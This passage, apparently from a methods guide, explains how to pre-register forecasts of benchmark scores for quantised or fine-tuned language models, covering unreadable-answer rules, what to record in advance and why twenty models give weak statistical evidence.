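Suppose 36 of the copy's 1,000 answers were unreadable because it ran out of space or used the wrong format. Counting them as wrong gives the score of 660 out of 1,000, or 66.0%. Leaving them out gives 660 out of 964, or 68.5%, which is very close to the forecast of 68.6%. Both rules have their uses, but a forecaster who hasn't chosen one in advance can pick whichever makes the forecast look more accurate.

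Thomas and colleagues planned to retry each invalid answer once and drop it if it was still invalid. Dropping these answers makes sense for labelling data, but it could hide damage in a quantised model, which may give more unreadable answers because of the quantisation. Counting them as wrong is usually safer for a benchmark forecast.

The same kind of choice arises at almost every step, so the registration has to fix all of the following:

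| Item | What to record | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Exact versions and hashes of the starting model and the modified model | The uploader replaces the file between the forecast and the test |
| Measurement code | Software versions, number format, measurement text and the complete formula | The forecaster tries several texts or KL functions and keeps the most convenient forecast |
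| Benchmark version | The questions and the answer key | A corrected key changes the score |
| Prompts and settings | Wording, solved examples, sampling temperature, length limit and number of runs | The two models' scores come from different set-ups |
| Exclusions | Treatment of unreadable answers, crashed tests and models that won't load | The forecaster drops difficult cases after seeing them |
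| Scoring rule | Error measure, reference forecast, reference interval and number of models | The forecaster picks a measure that favours the method, or stops after a lucky streak |

The forecaster should test the starting model with the same code used to test the modified model, instead of taking its score from a published table. Comparing the two sets of results also shows which questions changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, which is needed to calculate a paired standard error.

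### How little 20 models reveal

A method's 80% intervals are well calibrated if about 80% of the results fall inside them. One forecast can't show this, and twenty don't show much either. If the intervals are perfectly calibrated and the errors are independent, the expected number of results inside is 16 out of 20, but the count falls anywhere from 13 to 19 about 96% of the time.

An overconfident forecaster could easily pass such a test. If their 80% intervals really contain only 60% of results, there is still a 42% chance that 13 or more of the 20 results fall inside. Even exactly 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. Narrowing that range to about 5 points on either side would take roughly 250 models.

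Comparing average errors uses more of the information in each result, but 20 models may still be too few. Suppose a method's error is on average 0.5 points smaller than the no-change forecast's, and this advantage has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across models. With 20 models, the 95% interval for the average advantage runs from about −0.2 to 1.2 points, so the method might be no better than assuming no change.

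Related models add even less information than their number suggests. If ten of the 20 models are quantised copies of one starting model, a single wrong assumption about that model could spoil all ten forecasts. In an extreme case of this problem, Lin and colleagues' final test contained 30,720 combinations of time and region but only five price spikes, which fell on three days. Using the language model improved their day-ahead forecasts by 0.37% (95% interval −9.74% to 1.39%), which they called inconclusive.

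Spikes were also much rarer in the test period, following within 24 hours in 1.56% of cases, compared with 14.0% in the older data used for development. Forecasts for modified models could face a similar shift if a method is developed on many badly damaged fine-tunes and the next month's uploads are mostly sound. Registering forecasts over several months, for models from many uploaders, would help reveal such a shift.
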